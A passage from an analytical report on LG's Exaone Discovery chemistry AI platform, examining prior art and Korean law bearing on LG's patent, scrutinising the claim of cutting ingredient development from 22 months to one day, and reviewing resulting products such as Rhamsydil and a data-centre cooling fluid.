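Every column in the table has an entry from before July 2023, but no row is complete. Apart from LG's own demonstration, the systems fall into two groups. Some only read documents, while others answer questions and design experiments but need a chemist to supply the molecule. LG's patent covers the connection between these two kinds of system.

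### How OpenChemIE connects a label to a drawing

OpenChemIE contains the closest known counterpart to LG's labels. Fan, Qian and colleagues (2024), all at MIT, built it partly to handle papers whose text refers to a molecule only by the label printed beside its drawing, such as "4a". A program that reads only the text can extract the fact that 1a turned into 4a under certain conditions, but it can't identify either substance.

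The toolkit solves this in four steps:

1. It divides the paper into figures, text and tables.
2. A model called MolCoref goes through each figure and writes out a list of boxes. For every molecule it gives four numbers, the coordinates of two opposite corners, followed by a marker that means "molecule". If the molecule has a printed label, the model immediately gives four numbers for the label's box and a marker that means "identifier". The order of the list therefore records the pairing, because a label always belongs to the molecule just before it.
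3. MolScribe, the recognition program that LG used for comparison, converts the contents of each molecule box to SMILES. An ordinary text-recognition program, EasyOCR, reads the label. For one figure in the paper, this produces a table of eight molecules, from 6a to 6h.
4. Another model looks for reactions in the text. Whenever it comes to a label, the software replaces it with the SMILES string from the table, so "1a gives 4a" becomes a reaction between two known structures.

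The labels also help when a paper shows a reaction once in general form, with placeholders. For instance, label 3g marks a specific version of general product 3. The software finds the general structure inside the drawing of 3g, treats the leftover atoms as the variable part and inserts them into the starting material. It can recover a complete reaction this way without a drawing of the specific starting material.

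MolCoref scored an F1 of 90.1% for pairing labels with molecules in 1,696 diagrams. ChemSchematicResolver, which uses hand-written rules, scored 46.0%. Of the pairings it made, 83.8% were right, but it found fewer than a third of the correct pairings. A patent examiner would not care much about the difference, because a program can count as prior art even if it works badly. For the labelling step, ChemSchematicResolver is in some ways more useful prior art for a challenger, because its 2020 release predates any plausible filing date.

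OpenChemIE uses the labels printed in the paper, whereas LG says its system assigns its own. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, EasyOCR misread the printed label "3g" as "39", and the software lost the connection to product 3. MolCoref also had trouble with molecules that had several labels. A system that assigns its own labels cannot misread them, and it can label a molecule that the author left unnumbered.

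OpenChemIE also resolves labels in sentences from the paper, not in a researcher's question, and it makes no predictions. But in its fourth step it finds a label in text and replaces it with the stored structure, which is very close to what LG appears to do with "m3". A challenger would argue that doing the same with a sentence typed by a user takes no invention, but could cite OpenChemIE only if LG filed after April 2024.

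### LG's own demonstration

LG's public demonstration on 19 July 2023 may be some of the best evidence against its patent. Staff went through most of the workflow's steps by asking the AI questions. In its release, LG named the technology behind three of the steps: Deep Document Understanding for reading, Universal Molecular Design for proposing structures, and Neural Chemical Synthesis for predicting the outcome of a synthesis.

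The press release doesn't mention labels, so on its own it probably does not destroy the novelty of a claim that requires them. But what the audience could see and hear at the demonstration also counts. If the screen showed tags such as "m3" and the presenter asked about them, the demonstration may have disclosed every element of the claim. A recording of the event would be better evidence than the press release. LG's plan to open the platform to its own chemists later that year matters less, because employees normally have a duty of confidentiality and their use would not make the invention public.

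LG could reply that watching a demonstration does not teach anyone how to build the system. An earlier disclosure normally has to give a skilled person enough information to understand and carry out the invention, and a skilled person would learn very little from the name "Universal Molecular Design" on a slide. The strength of this reply depends on the patent's claims. If they specify how the software assigns labels and passes structures to the prediction model, the demonstration probably revealed much less than LG later patented. If they merely list the steps, as LG's summary does, a challenger can answer that the audience learned about as much as the claims contain.

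#### The filing date and the grace period

Article 30 of the Patent Act lets an applicant exclude its own disclosures from the prior art if it made them in the 12 months before filing in Korea. The applicant has to ask for this and supply evidence of the disclosure, normally within 30 days of filing. It can correct an omission later for a fee, until the patent office registers the patent. The grace period doesn't cover independent work by others, so ChemCrow and Coscientist count as prior art no matter how soon after them LG filed.

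LG probably filed the patent application between mid-July 2023 and late November 2024, judging from the likely US counterpart. The exact date within that period makes a large difference to whether the workflow was new. LG had already shown its document-reading technology in December 2022, as Bae (2022) reported in *LG Group think tank unveils breakthrough AI tech Exaone*.

| LG's Korean filing | December 2022 event | July 2023 demonstration | OpenChemIE |
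|---|---|---|---|
| Before the demonstration | Excluded if LG asked | Too late to count | Too late to count |
| From then to 8 December 2023 | Excluded if LG asked | Excluded if LG asked | Too late to count |
| 9 December 2023 to March 2024 | Counts | Excluded if LG asked | Too late to count |
| April to 19 July 2024 | Counts | Excluded if LG asked | Counts |
| 20 July 2024 or later | Counts | Counts | Counts |

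The best guess is that LG first filed on the day of the demonstration. If so, the hour could matter, because Korean examiners consider the time of a disclosure as well as the date, so an application filed at nine in the morning would come before a presentation at ten. The order might not matter if LG asked for the grace period, as a careful patent attorney probably would have done.

The United States and Japan also allow a one-year grace period, but Europe has no general grace period for an applicant's own public disclosures. If LG filed even one day after the demonstration, a European examiner could cite everything shown there against the application.

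### Systems that came later

Several groups have since built systems that overlap with LG's. In ChemEAGLE, described in a July 2025 preprint from a group in Hong Kong, a general AI model divides the work of reading a paper among specialised agents, each with its own chemistry tools. Its F1 score on a set of complicated reaction figures was 80.8%, against 35.6% for the best earlier system. MoleculeMiner, also from 2025, links drawings of molecules to the tables that report their data. MolMole itself, from Jo and colleagues, came out only in May 2025.

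None of these can defeat the patent, because LG must have filed before late November 2024. However, if another company had filed a Korean application describing the same invention before LG did, that application could destroy the novelty of LG's claims even if it was published only after LG filed. An examiner could not use it to argue that the claims were obvious.

The later systems show that many people were working on the problem. A challenger could argue from this that LG's workflow was the natural next step once language models could call chemistry tools. LG could reply that these groups took until 2025, and that ChemEAGLE and MoleculeMiner still mainly read documents rather than design molecules. Neither argument would matter much legally, because the legal test is what a skilled person could easily have done on the filing date. Still, the number of similar projects makes it harder to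 believe that the general idea was unusual.

### The case for the patent

LG's best argument is that nobody outside LG is known to have joined the two groups of systems in the table before July 2023, even though both already existed. Programs had been converting drawings to SMILES for years, and chemists badly wanted to search old papers. Yet ChemCrow still needed a name or a SMILES string, which suggests that the combination may not have been easy.

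The steps also depend on each other. With the labels, the language model doesn't have to copy long SMILES strings, so the extracted structure reaches the prediction model without copying errors. If LG's application explains this effect, the steps together have a technical effect that none has alone, like the balance and printer that correct an error together. The Supreme Court's instruction to consider a claim as a whole would help LG here. So would its warnings against hindsight, since almost any invention looks like a list of familiar parts to someone who has just read the patent.

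An examiner also considered whether the workflow was new and granted the patent. The examiner's file would show which documents the office considered. If it includes ChemCrow and one of the label-reading programs, the grant is much stronger evidence of novelty than if it includes neither. DigitalToday quotes an LG official who called the patent an example of "innovation that goes beyond existing technologies", but LG did not say which technologies it meant.

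### The case against it

A challenger would probably begin with ChemCrow. It already let a chemist ask questions in ordinary language, chose suitable tools, designed syntheses and predicted products. A developer can also add a tool by describing to the model what the tool does. By July 2023 anyone could download MolScribe, whose SMILES output ChemCrow's tools accept. Adding MolScribe to ChemCrow looks like ordinary engineering, and the reason to do it was obvious, since it would save chemists from typing in structures by hand.

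The labels are the remaining part of the workflow that might be new. Chemists have numbered the compounds in their papers for generations, and in 2020 ChemSchematicResolver linked such numbers to structures automatically. Software also commonly gives items in a list short names so that people can refer to them. Unless LG's labels do something less familiar, it would be hard to base a patent on them. ChemCrow may have lacked this feature simply because its developers had been working with GPT-4 for only a few weeks when they released the first version. The field was moving fast, so a gap of a few months is weak evidence that the feature was difficult to develop.

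The challenge would be easier if the Korean claims resembled the abstract of the US application in IPQwery's listing. That abstract has no labels, and much of it describes retrieval-augmented generation, a method known since 2020. In this method, software stores pieces of a document, finds the ones relevant to a question and gives them to a language model. LG's version gives them to a model that predicts chemical reactions. ChemCrow had both a literature search of this kind and a reaction predictor, but used them as separate tools. LG would have to show that feeding the search results directly into the predictor was more than a minor change.

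The disagreement is therefore mostly about the labels and how LG's claims describe their use. Someone with the patent's full text and filing date could quickly settle much of it.

### How a challenge would proceed

Anyone with a legitimate interest, typically a competitor, can ask the patent office's tribunal for an invalidation trial under Article 133. They can do this at any time, even after the patent expires, because LG could still claim damages for earlier infringement. The challenger has to identify the prior art and explain why it makes the patent invalid. The challenger can also argue that LG's application doesn't explain the invention well enough for others to carry it out, which is a real risk for a patent that covers steps ranging from reading a PDF to designing a molecule.

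Three administrative judges decide the case. The losing side can appeal to the IP High Court, where the challenger may introduce new documents, and then to the Supreme Court. An invalidated patent is treated as though it had never existed. The tribunal considers each claim separately, so LG could lose a broad claim and keep a narrow one. In recent years challengers have won about two in five of the patent cases the tribunal decided, or slightly more. That rate is a poor guide to the average patent, because companies rarely pay to challenge one unless it is both troublesome to them and vulnerable.

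A defendant in an infringement case can challenge the patent without going to the tribunal first. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that the court hearing the case may reject the owner's claim as an abuse of rights if the patent clearly lacks an inventive step. The patent stays on the register, but the owner can't enforce it against that defendant.

LG could defend itself by narrowing its claims during the trial, for example by adding details of how the software assigns a label, stores the structure and retrieves it for the prediction model. This would make the patent easier to distinguish from ChemCrow and from LG's own demonstration, but a competitor that handled its labels differently might no longer infringe.

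## What does the cut from 22 months to one day measure?

The one day is how long LG took to predict the properties of a long list of substances by computer. The 22 months is probably how long chemists used to take to develop a cosmetic ingredient, including laboratory work. If so, the two figures cover different work, and their ratio doesn't measure how much faster LG now develops cosmetics.

### What LG claimed in February 2026

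LG claimed that it had checked more than 40 million substances for cosmetic properties, ease of synthesis and harmful products. The last criterion could mean that the substance itself is toxic, that making it creates harmful by-products, or that it turns into something harmful on the skin, and each of these requires a different prediction.

Asia Business Daily called the 40 million "synthesized substances", but Financial News must be right that LG was assessing what a synthesis would produce. The largest drug companies store a few million compounds, so LG can't have had samples of 40 million. LG would also have had little reason to ask whether a substance was easy to make if somebody had already made it. Both English phrases probably come from one Korean expression about the results of synthesis, which a translator attached to the wrong noun.

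The Korean wording of LG's later announcements fits this reading. In September 김 described Exaone Discovery as predicting the results of synthesis (합성 결과를 예측하는). The same report uses the verb 검토하다, "to review", for LG's work on a list of candidates, which does not imply an experiment.

### The history of the 22-month figure

The figure is older than the patent announcement. In July 2025, Kim (2025), in *[Dongwon Kim’s Eye-T] From General AI to Expert AI* reported that Exaone Discovery had shortened the development of a core ingredient for functional cosmetics from 22 months to one day. Kim did not give the number of substances, but wrote that the model had learned the properties of around 100 types of chemical substance. If that means 100 individual substances, it is a tiny training set for judging 40 million. It may instead mean 100 families of substances, or 100 properties.

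A year later LG gave a similar account of Rhamsydil, a hair-loss care ingredient that LG AI Research found with LG Household & Health Care, the group's cosmetics company. This time the list had 420,000 candidates. LG's own July account does not mention 22 months. Neither does 장 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 임우형 LG AI연구원장 "AI 경쟁, 성능만으론 안돼…전문가 AI로 승부수*, which reported only that the companies found a "promising" substance in a day. But Nam, covering the same September event, wrote that such a discovery "typically takes 22 months".

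| Date of report | Task | Substances | Earlier time | New time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Developing a core ingredient for functional cosmetics | Not given | 22 months | One day | Kim |
| February 2026 | Reviewing substances for cosmetics | More than 40 million | 22 months | One day | Financial News |
| July 2026 | Screening compounds for hair-loss care | More than 420,000 | Not given | One day | LG AI Research |
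| September 2026 | Discovering Rhamsydil | 420,000 | 22 months | One day | Nam |

The baseline stayed at 22 months when the list shrank from 40 million substances to 420,000. If 22 months was the time needed to go through the longer list, the shorter one should have taken about a week. The unchanged baseline makes sense if 22 months is how long it usually takes to develop an ingredient, because chemists working by hand would never have gone through either list.

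### Two projects, two stages or an error?

LG has not explained how the two lists are related, but they may belong to separate projects. In its July account, LG AI Research listed hair-care ingredients and cosmetics as separate uses of the platform, and the February requirements do not mention hair. Ko's 2025 post also described a cosmetics project aimed at better solubility and safety.

They could also be two stages of one search. A quick first filter that rejected 99% of 40 million substances would leave about 400,000, which LG could then have examined more carefully. Korean law counts products that relieve hair loss as functional cosmetics, so Kim's 2025 report could already have been about Rhamsydil. But nobody at LG has described a two-stage search, and the reported time is "one day" for both lists.

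One of the figures may also be a mistake. Korean counts large numbers in units of ten thousand (만), so 420,000 is 42만 and 42 million is 4,200만. "More than 40 million" would be a natural way to round 42 million, and someone could have added or dropped a factor of 100. If so, the February figure is more likely to be wrong, because LG repeated 420,000 in July and September. Both newspapers printed 40 million in February, so the mistake would have been in LG's announcement rather than in a translation.

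The simplest explanation is that there were two separate screens, since this doesn't require anyone to have made a mistake or left out a stage. There is little evidence for it, though, and LG could settle the question with a brief statement.

### Is the speed believable?

Forty million substances a day is about 460 a second. This is realistic for a model that predicts properties from a flat structure, especially if LG spread the work over several graphics cards. Fang and colleagues' recognition model processes about 1,500 drawings a second on a single card, and interpreting an image generally takes more computing than running a small network on a list of atoms and bonds.

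LG can't have simulated every substance in physical detail in one day. If a quantum-mechanical calculation took one computer an hour per molecule, finishing 40 million in a day would need about 1.7 million computers. LG must have used a much faster method for at least most of the substances, and faster methods are usually less accurate.

Screening the Rhamsydil list in one day means checking only about five substances a second. At the February speed, LG would have finished in 15 minutes. LG may have done more work on each candidate, for instance by simulating how well it fits into a protein involved in hair growth. If that took 30 seconds per molecule, about 150 processors could get through the list in a day. The day may also include time people spent preparing the list and reviewing the results, or "one day" could just be a loose way of saying it was quick.

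In either case, the one-day figure probably leaves out the time it took to collect measurements, train the models and check them before the screening could begin. Leaving this out is reasonable if LG uses the same models for many projects. But if each new kind of ingredient needs new measurements, the preparation is part of the time the project takes.

### What took 22 months?

Reviewing 40 million substances in 22 months, or about 670 days, would have meant covering about 60,000 a day, more new substances than any laboratory can make and test. Based on LG's 2023 forecast, which started from more than 10,000 trial syntheses over 40 months, a realistic pace might be about 250 a month. At that rate, a laboratory would make and test 5,500 substances in 22 months and need more than 13,000 years for 40 million.

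Even the shorter list, of 420,000 substances, is far too long for a laboratory to make and test in 22 months, because it would have to handle more than 600 a day. Drug companies have robots that test many more than that each day, but the robots work with samples that chemists have already made.

The old process could have been a slower computer simulation of the same list. LG said in 2022 that people searched for materials by simulation as well as by experiment. At an hour per molecule, about 2,500 computers could have examined 40 million molecules in 22 months. If so, LG compared two methods for the same task, and the gain is real and impressive.

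The descriptions of the old process point to laboratory work instead. Kim wrote about developing an ingredient, and Nam about discovering one. Asia Business Daily introduced the February figure by describing the usual cycle of design, synthesis and testing. The 22 months therefore most likely refers to a project in which chemists made and tested a few hundred or a few thousand substances. A figure as specific as 22 also looks more like a record of one project than a rough estimate.

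LG's comparison would then understate what the computer made possible, because a person could never have considered 40 million molecules. It would also overstate the time saved, because the 22 months would have produced an actual substance and measurements of what it did, while the day produced only a list of predictions.

### 670 times faster, or dozens?

Cutting a process from 22 months to one day makes it about 670 times faster. According to DigitalToday, LG said in the same announcement that Exaone Discovery finds promising candidates "dozens of times" faster than existing methods. At 20 to 90 times the old speed, a 22-month task would take between one and five weeks.

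Both claims could be true. If LG needed two weeks to prepare the list and check the best candidates, and the computation took one day, the whole task would take 15 days, about 45 times faster than 22 months. The lower figure might also be an average over projects in which the platform helped less. LG has not said how it arrived at either number.

The size of the gain also depends on which quantities LG compares. If the old laboratory examined 5,500 substances in 22 months and the computer examined 40 million in a day, the number examined per day rose almost five million times. That figure is even less useful than the figure of 670, because it compares predictions with measurements. For a cosmetics company, the best measure would be the time and money needed to get an ingredient that meets all the requirements.

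### How much of a project does it save?

Consider a hypothetical project that takes 40 months, of which 22 go on reviewing candidates. The other stages are invented too.

| Stage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements and collecting data | 2 months | 2 months |
| Reviewing candidates | 22 months | 1 day |
| Making and testing the best ones | 8 months | 8 months |
| Safety tests | 5 months | 5 months |
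| Preparing for production | 3 months | 3 months |
| **Total** | **40 months** | **18 months** |

The review became 670 times faster, but the project became only 2.2 times faster. The general rule is:

new total = unchanged work + (old review time / speed-up)

Here the total is 18 + 22/670, or about 18.03 months. A computer that finished in a second would save only one more day, so any larger saving has to come from the other 18 months.

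The saving is smaller if the original 22 months included laboratory work that the project still needs. Suppose ten of those months were spent making and testing substances, and the candidates the computer picks need the same work. The project would then save only 12 months and take 28 months.

Good screening can also shorten the later stages. If it gives the laboratory better candidates, chemists would make and test fewer that fail, and the eight months in the table might become three, bringing the total to 13 months. This indirect saving could matter more than the computer's speed, but it depends on how accurate the predictions are.

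### The forecast of 40 months to five

LG's July 2023 forecast of a cut from 40 months to five did cover whole projects. LG wrote that it "expected" (예상) this in both the Korean and English versions. It made the forecast before opening the platform to its own chemists, so the forecast could not have been based on their results.

The forecast was more ambitious than the later claim. Cutting 22 months from a 40-month project leaves 18 months, and LG would have to cut another 13 to reach the forecast five.

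The forecast also implies that some of the work would not shrink. If trial syntheses fell from 10,000 to 50, in line with LG's prediction of a few dozen, a project consisting only of syntheses would be 200 times shorter, at about six days. LG forecast five months, so it presumably allowed nearly five months for everything else. That is tight for cosmetics, where a shelf-life test commonly takes three months or more, even when the laboratory keeps the product warm to speed up ageing.

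LG has not published evidence that any project met the forecast. LG AI Research's *AI for industrial sites evolves into the EXAONE Ecosystem!* (2025), an account of the institute's public event two years later, gives time savings for other products but does not mention Exaone Discovery. A model that reads tissue images cuts the time for a diagnosis from more than two weeks to less than a minute, and a tool that checks training data for copyright problems works 45 times as fast as human experts.

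The next public event, in September 2026, included one relevant result, from a trial LG AI Research had carried out with the oil refiner GS Caltex to find cooling fluids for data centres. According to 김, the platform recommended candidates likely to meet the performance targets, which reportedly shortened development compared with existing methods. The report gives no figure for the time saved.

If LG's chemists got access in late 2023 as planned, a team could have completed seven five-month projects one after another by early December 2026. LG had not publicised one by then. Companies often keep such results secret, so this doesn't prove that the forecast failed, but a company that publicises a one-day screening would have good reason to publicise a five-month project.

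### Why the laboratory still has work to do

Candidates still need laboratory testing after fast screening because good ones are rare, and even an accurate filter passes many bad ones. Suppose 42 of 420,000 candidates would make good ingredients, and a filter passes 90% of the good ones and rejects 99% of the bad ones. The shortlist would contain about 38 good candidates (0.90 × 42) and about 4,200 bad ones (0.01 × 419,958), so fewer than one in a hundred would be good.

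At 250 syntheses a month, making the whole shortlist would take about 17 months, which is most of the time the screening was supposed to save. But a company doesn't need all 38 and can stop when it has one that works, or a few in case the first fails a later test. The table gives the average number of substances chemists would have to make to find the first good one if they picked at random from those that passed.

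| Filter | Good ones passed | Bad ones passed | Made to find the first good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 419,958 | about 9,800 |
| Catches 40% of good, rejects 90% of bad | 17 | about 42,000 | about 2,300 |
| Catches 90% of good, rejects 99% of bad | 38 | about 4,200 | about 110 |
| Catches 90% of good, rejects 99.9% of bad | 38 | about 420 | about 12 |

The first and last rows are close to the start and end points of LG's 2023 forecast for syntheses. The numbers in the table are invented, so the match is not evidence that Exaone Discovery performs this well. It shows that LG's forecast is possible if the filter is extremely good at rejecting bad candidates.

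LG's published results are well short of that. Any filter that catches 90% of the good candidates and rejects 99% of the bad has a ROC-AUC of at least 0.89. The model behind LG's cosmetics project scored 0.756 on the best of its four toxicity datasets, which is closer to the second row of the table. LG may have much better models for the properties it cares about in a cosmetic, and it would need them to filter that well.

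Starting with a longer list doesn't raise the proportion of good substances on the shortlist. If LG starts with 40 million substances and the same share is good, there are 4,000 good ones to find, but the 99% filter also passes about 400,000 bad ones. If the added substances are mostly poor, as they may be when a program generates every variation it can, the proportion falls.

In practice, chemists do better than random picking because they start with the highest scores, use their own judgement and learn from each result. But the highest scores include a disproportionate number of the predictor's mistakes. A substance that meets all three of LG's requirements may still irritate skin, smell unpleasant or cost too much.

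LG evidently wants to speed up laboratory work next. According to 김, the AI in its planned autonomous laboratory will first propose the experiments most worth doing, with detailed tests where molecules look promising and a broader search where there is little data. It will also predict hazards and design only experiments within the temperatures and pressures the equipment can handle.

Robots that work around the clock could do up to three times as much as a laboratory that closes after eight hours, but they can't speed up a slow reaction or shorten a storage test. Park Je-seop, who leads a team at LG Chem that brings AI into research, listed what a robotic laboratory needs besides a good model, including reproducible data, safety rules for dangerous substances and a way to record anything unusual. Park wants researchers to keep making the final decisions.

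### What LG would have to publish

Outsiders could check the claim if LG published the following, most of which would not reveal a single molecule:

- **The start and end of the 22 months.** LG would need to say whether this was one project, an average or an estimate, and whether it included synthesis and testing.
- **The number of substances in the old process.** This should distinguish those that people only considered from those they made.
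- **The origin of the 40 million.** They might come from a database or from a program that generates structures. LG should also explain how they relate to the 420,000.
- **What happened during the day.** This means the number and type of computers, the properties they predicted, and whether the time includes preparing data and training models.
- **The number of substances that passed.** A review that leaves 20 candidates is much more useful than one that leaves 400,000.
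- **The laboratory results for those candidates.** LG should record its predictions before the tests and then report how many substances it made and how many met each requirement, including the failures.
- **The total time.** A fair comparison would give the months from the first request to a usable ingredient, for several projects with the platform and several similar ones without it.

The hardest thing to measure is how many good substances the filter rejected. In the example with 42 good candidates, the better filter rejects four of them along with more than 415,000 bad ones, so a laboratory that tested a thousand rejects would almost certainly find none of the four. LG could instead add to the list some known effective ingredients that the models had not trained on, and count how many pass. If 45 out of 50 passed, that would be reasonable evidence that the filter keeps about 90% of good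 ingredients, at least of the kinds that chemists already know.

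## What products have come out of the platform?

By early December 2026, LG had not announced the sale of any material found with Exaone Discovery. Rhamsydil, the hair-loss care ingredient, is the closest to the market, and in July LG was preparing to commercialise it. A cooling fluid for data centres exists as a sample, and a peptide drug is at the design stage. LG has yet to name a material from its battery or semiconductor work. Elsevier uses LG's technology in Reaxys to read documents, not to find new substances.

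### Rhamsydil

LG AI Research credits the discovery to LG Household & Health Care, the group's cosmetics company, in collaboration with the institute. The AI went through the list of candidates and, according to Nam, identified the most suitable one. LG has not said who did the rest of the work, but the cosmetics company presumably set the requirements, obtained the substance and tested it, since it has the laboratories and the institute mainly develops AI.

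Hair on the scalp grows about a centimetre a month, so a test of whether an ingredient prevents hair loss in people takes months.

#### How it might work

LG has not published Rhamsydil's chemical structure, the protein it acts on or the dose. The only clue LG has given is that the ingredient works "without steroid-derived compounds".

This may be a comparison with finasteride and dutasteride, the main pills for male hair loss. Both have a steroid's ring structure and block the enzyme that turns testosterone into a stronger hormone that shrinks sensitive hair follicles. Rhamsydil could block the same enzyme with a different kind of molecule, or it could do something else. LG might instead have meant the steroids that doctors inject for alopecia areata, in which the immune system attacks the follicles. It is therefore unclear which kind of hair loss the ingredient is for. Minoxidil, the standard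 hair-loss lotion, is not a steroid either, so being non-steroidal would not by itself make Rhamsydil unusual.

The name doesn't indicate whether the ingredient widens blood vessels. The World Health Organization reserves the ending "-dil" for drugs that do, such as minoxidil, but a company can give a cosmetic ingredient any name it likes.

#### The evidence that it works

LG says that Rhamsydil has shown efficacy in preventing hair loss and that the research was on the programme of the World Congress for Hair Research, but doesn't say which year. LG probably presented the work at the 14th congress, about six weeks before its announcement. That congress ran from 28 to 31 May 2026 in Seoul, according to AesMed (2026), a Korean hair-care company.

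LG has not said publicly how it tested the ingredient, how many people, if any, took part, or how large the effect was. In hair research, "efficacy" can refer to results from very different tests. The easiest uses dermal papilla cells, which sit at the base of the follicle and help control growth. Researchers can also keep whole follicles alive in a dish for a week or so, or shave mice and see how quickly the fur returns. Many substances that do well in these tests have little effect in people.

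A trial in people needs a comparison group, because hair counts change with the seasons and volunteers may look after their hair better during a study. In a 2002 trial of minoxidil by Elise Olsen and colleagues, men who used a 5% solution for 48 weeks gained 18.6 hairs per square centimetre, compared with 3.9 for men who used a placebo. Without the placebo group, the researchers would have overestimated minoxidil's effect by about a quarter.

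Innovo Therapeutics, another Korean company, has already published a trial of this kind for a cosmetic it developed with its own AI platform, DeepZema. *Hair Growth-Promoting Effects of a Multi-Targeted Cosmetic Formulation* (2026) describes a 24-week randomised controlled trial in people with androgenetic alopecia, the common inherited form of hair loss, and names the three proteins that the ingredients block. The researchers came from Innovo and a skin-testing firm, so the trial was hardly independent, but anyone can look up what they did, which nobody outside LG can yet do for Rhamsydil.

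LG Household & Health Care has published research on hair before. Asia Business Daily's *LG Household & Health Care Develops Ingredients to Promote Hair Growth* covers its study of Cnidium officinale, a medicinal herb the company has researched since 2009. The study appeared in *Scientific Reports*, and LG said the ingredients activated dermal papilla cells and kept more hair in the growth phase than minoxidil did. These results are not evidence for Rhamsydil, which is a different product, but the earlier publication makes it plausible that a paper on Rhamsydil will follow, perhaps once LG has filed its patents.

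#### Is it on sale?

Reports of LG's July 2026 announcement disagree on whether Rhamsydil has been commercialised. The Asia Business Daily described it as "discovered and commercialized using AI" and wrote that LG had unveiled "actual products". LG AI Research and The Investor (2026) say it is still being prepared for commercialisation.

LG's version is almost certainly right, because a company has little reason to hide that its product is on sale. The "actual products" were probably the samples that The Investor saw on LG's stand. A Korean reporter would naturally call these 실물, meaning the real thing rather than a picture, and a translator could easily render that as "products". In September Nam was still describing a substance that "could help prevent hair loss", and no launch was public by early December.

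The requirements LG must meet before a launch depend on the country and on the claims it wants to make on the label. In South Korea, companies can sell a functional cosmetic for hair loss with relatively little paperwork if they use ingredients from a short list of familiar ones, such as biotin. For a new active ingredient, they must give the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety evidence that it is safe and effective. LG has not announced that Rhamsydil has passed this review.

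Exports would be harder. *Shiny Hair, Thick and Lush* (Han and Kim, 2026) explains that Japan classes hair-loss products as quasi-drugs, while China classes them as special-use cosmetics and requires an efficacy evaluation for each one. It says the United States treats them as over-the-counter drugs, but a new ingredient sold there to prevent hair loss needs full drug approval, with clinical trials. LG could avoid this by selling Rhamsydil there in an ordinary shampoo that promises only healthier-looking hair. Its Dr. Groot brand would be suitable and was due to reach about 400 American Sephora stores in August 2026, but LG has not said which brand will use the ingredient.

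LG also has competition in South Korea. According to Han and Kim, Amorepacific used AI and molecular modelling on more than 8,000 ingredients to develop Tripeptide-132, which strengthens the keratin in hair. Amorepacific's in-house tests found that hair became up to 44% stronger. That figure is the best case, and a company's own test is modest evidence, but LG has not published even that much about Rhamsydil.

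#### Other cosmetic ingredients

LG has also mentioned a cosmetic ingredient with better solubility and safety, in Ko's 2025 post. Ko didn't name it or give measurements, and it might be Rhamsydil. LG also hasn't named any product from the much larger cosmetics review it announced with the patent in February 2026.

### The cooling fluid for data centres

In immersion cooling, operators put processors and other electronics directly into an oil that doesn't conduct electricity, as 황 (2026), in *LG전자, GS건설·美 GRC와 AIDC 액침냉각 기술 공동개발*, explains. The oil carries the heat away much better than air. The amount it removes each second is:

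heat = density × flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

If a rack of AI servers gives off 100 kilowatts and the coolant warms by 10 °C as it passes through, a typical oil has to flow at about 5.8 litres a second. This is for an oil with a density of 0.82 kilograms per litre and a heat capacity of 2.1 kilojoules per kilogram per degree. Air would have to flow at about 8,300 litres a second.

Besides carrying heat, the fluid must be thin enough to pump through narrow gaps between components, hard to ignite, and safe for technicians who reach into the tank. It also must not slow or distort the electrical signals on the circuit boards.

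These requirements conflict, which makes the fluid a good problem for a design program. Decane, a chain of ten carbon atoms, is thin, but its vapour can catch fire at about 46 °C, close to the temperature of a warm tank. Hexadecane, with 16 carbons, is much safer, with a flash point of about 135 °C, but it is more than three times as thick and freezes at 18 °C. Adding branches to the chain might stop it freezing but make another property worse.

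#### What AI predicted and what people measured

김 describes LG's trial with the refiner GS Caltex as a proof of concept, but doesn't name the properties in the performance target. Viscosity, flash point and heat capacity would be obvious choices, since a model can learn to predict all three from a molecule's structure.

There are no published measurements of the fluid. LG brought a sample to its July exhibition, so someone has made or blended it, and GS Caltex very probably tested it in the laboratory. LG's English announcement called the fluid "jointly developed", which suggests the work is finished, but The Asia Business Daily wrote the same week that the companies were still co-developing it, and 황 wrote the same in September. 황's later report is the better guide, and it fits 김's description of a proof of concept.

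The hardest tests are probably still to come. 이 (2026), in *정유사, 데이터센터 액침냉각유 실증 경쟁 본격화*, reports that Korean refiners are now competing to prove their fluids in real servers, where the main criteria include compatibility with the components and long-term stability. Oil can make rubber seals swell, or draw the softener out of cable insulation until it cracks. A model based only on the oil's molecules will miss these effects, because they also depend on the rubber and the plastic. Commercial fluids also usually contain additives, so the finished product can behave differently from the molecule the AI recommended.

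GS Caltex has sold an immersion fluid under its Kixx brand since 2023, so a report that it is supplying a data centre would not necessarily be about the Exaone fluid. LG Electronics also has separate immersion projects. In October it signed an agreement with GS Engineering & Construction and GRC, an American company that makes immersion tanks. 황 (2026), in *LG전자, SK엔무브와 AI 데이터센터 열관리 협력⋯차세대 냉매 공동개발*, reports that a month earlier LG Electronics had signed one with SK Enmove, which makes cooling fluids and competes with GS Caltex. Neither agreement mentions Exaone Discovery.

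#### Microsoft's coolant

Microsoft reported a very similar result in May 2025, when it introduced its research platform, Microsoft Discovery. Its researchers used AI models and simulations to screen about 367,000 candidates for an immersion coolant free of PFAS, the long-lasting fluorine compounds that regulators are restricting. The search took about 200 hours. A partner then made the chosen fluid in less than four months, and Microsoft showed a computer running a video game while submerged in it.

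Microsoft's evidence is somewhat better than LG's. Microsoft said how long both the search and the synthesis took and that the measured properties closely matched the predictions, while LG has said nothing comparable about its fluid. But Microsoft's announcement did not include the molecule's structure or any of the measurements, so outsiders could not check how close the match was. Running a computer for a demonstration also doesn't show whether its cables will be intact after five years.

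The LG project may have the easier path to a product. GS Caltex makes lubricants in bulk and already has customers for immersion fluid, while Microsoft would need a manufacturer. But Microsoft could test a coolant in its own enormous data centres and be the first customer.

### An oral peptide for obesity

In June 2026 LG AI Research agreed to develop drugs with D&D Pharmatech, a Korean company that specialises in GLP-1 drugs, the family that includes Ozempic. Kim (2026) describes the division of work in *LG ExaOne Advances New Drug Development Model*. LG analyses the structure of the disease target and designs peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. D&D Pharmatech makes and tests them, improves their structure, turns them into a pill, runs the animal and human trials and deals with regulators.

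The first goal is a pill that reduces fat while preserving muscle. People taking current drugs lose some muscle along with the fat, which is a particular worry for older patients.

Most peptide drugs are injected because digestive enzymes break peptides down and little of what survives gets through the gut wall. The partners plan to use macrocyclic peptides, in which the chain forms a ring. Rings are harder for many enzymes to break down, and a few such drugs work by mouth, including ciclosporin, which transplant patients have taken for decades. But each change that helps a peptide survive the gut may also weaken its effect on the target, so the designer has to consider both together.

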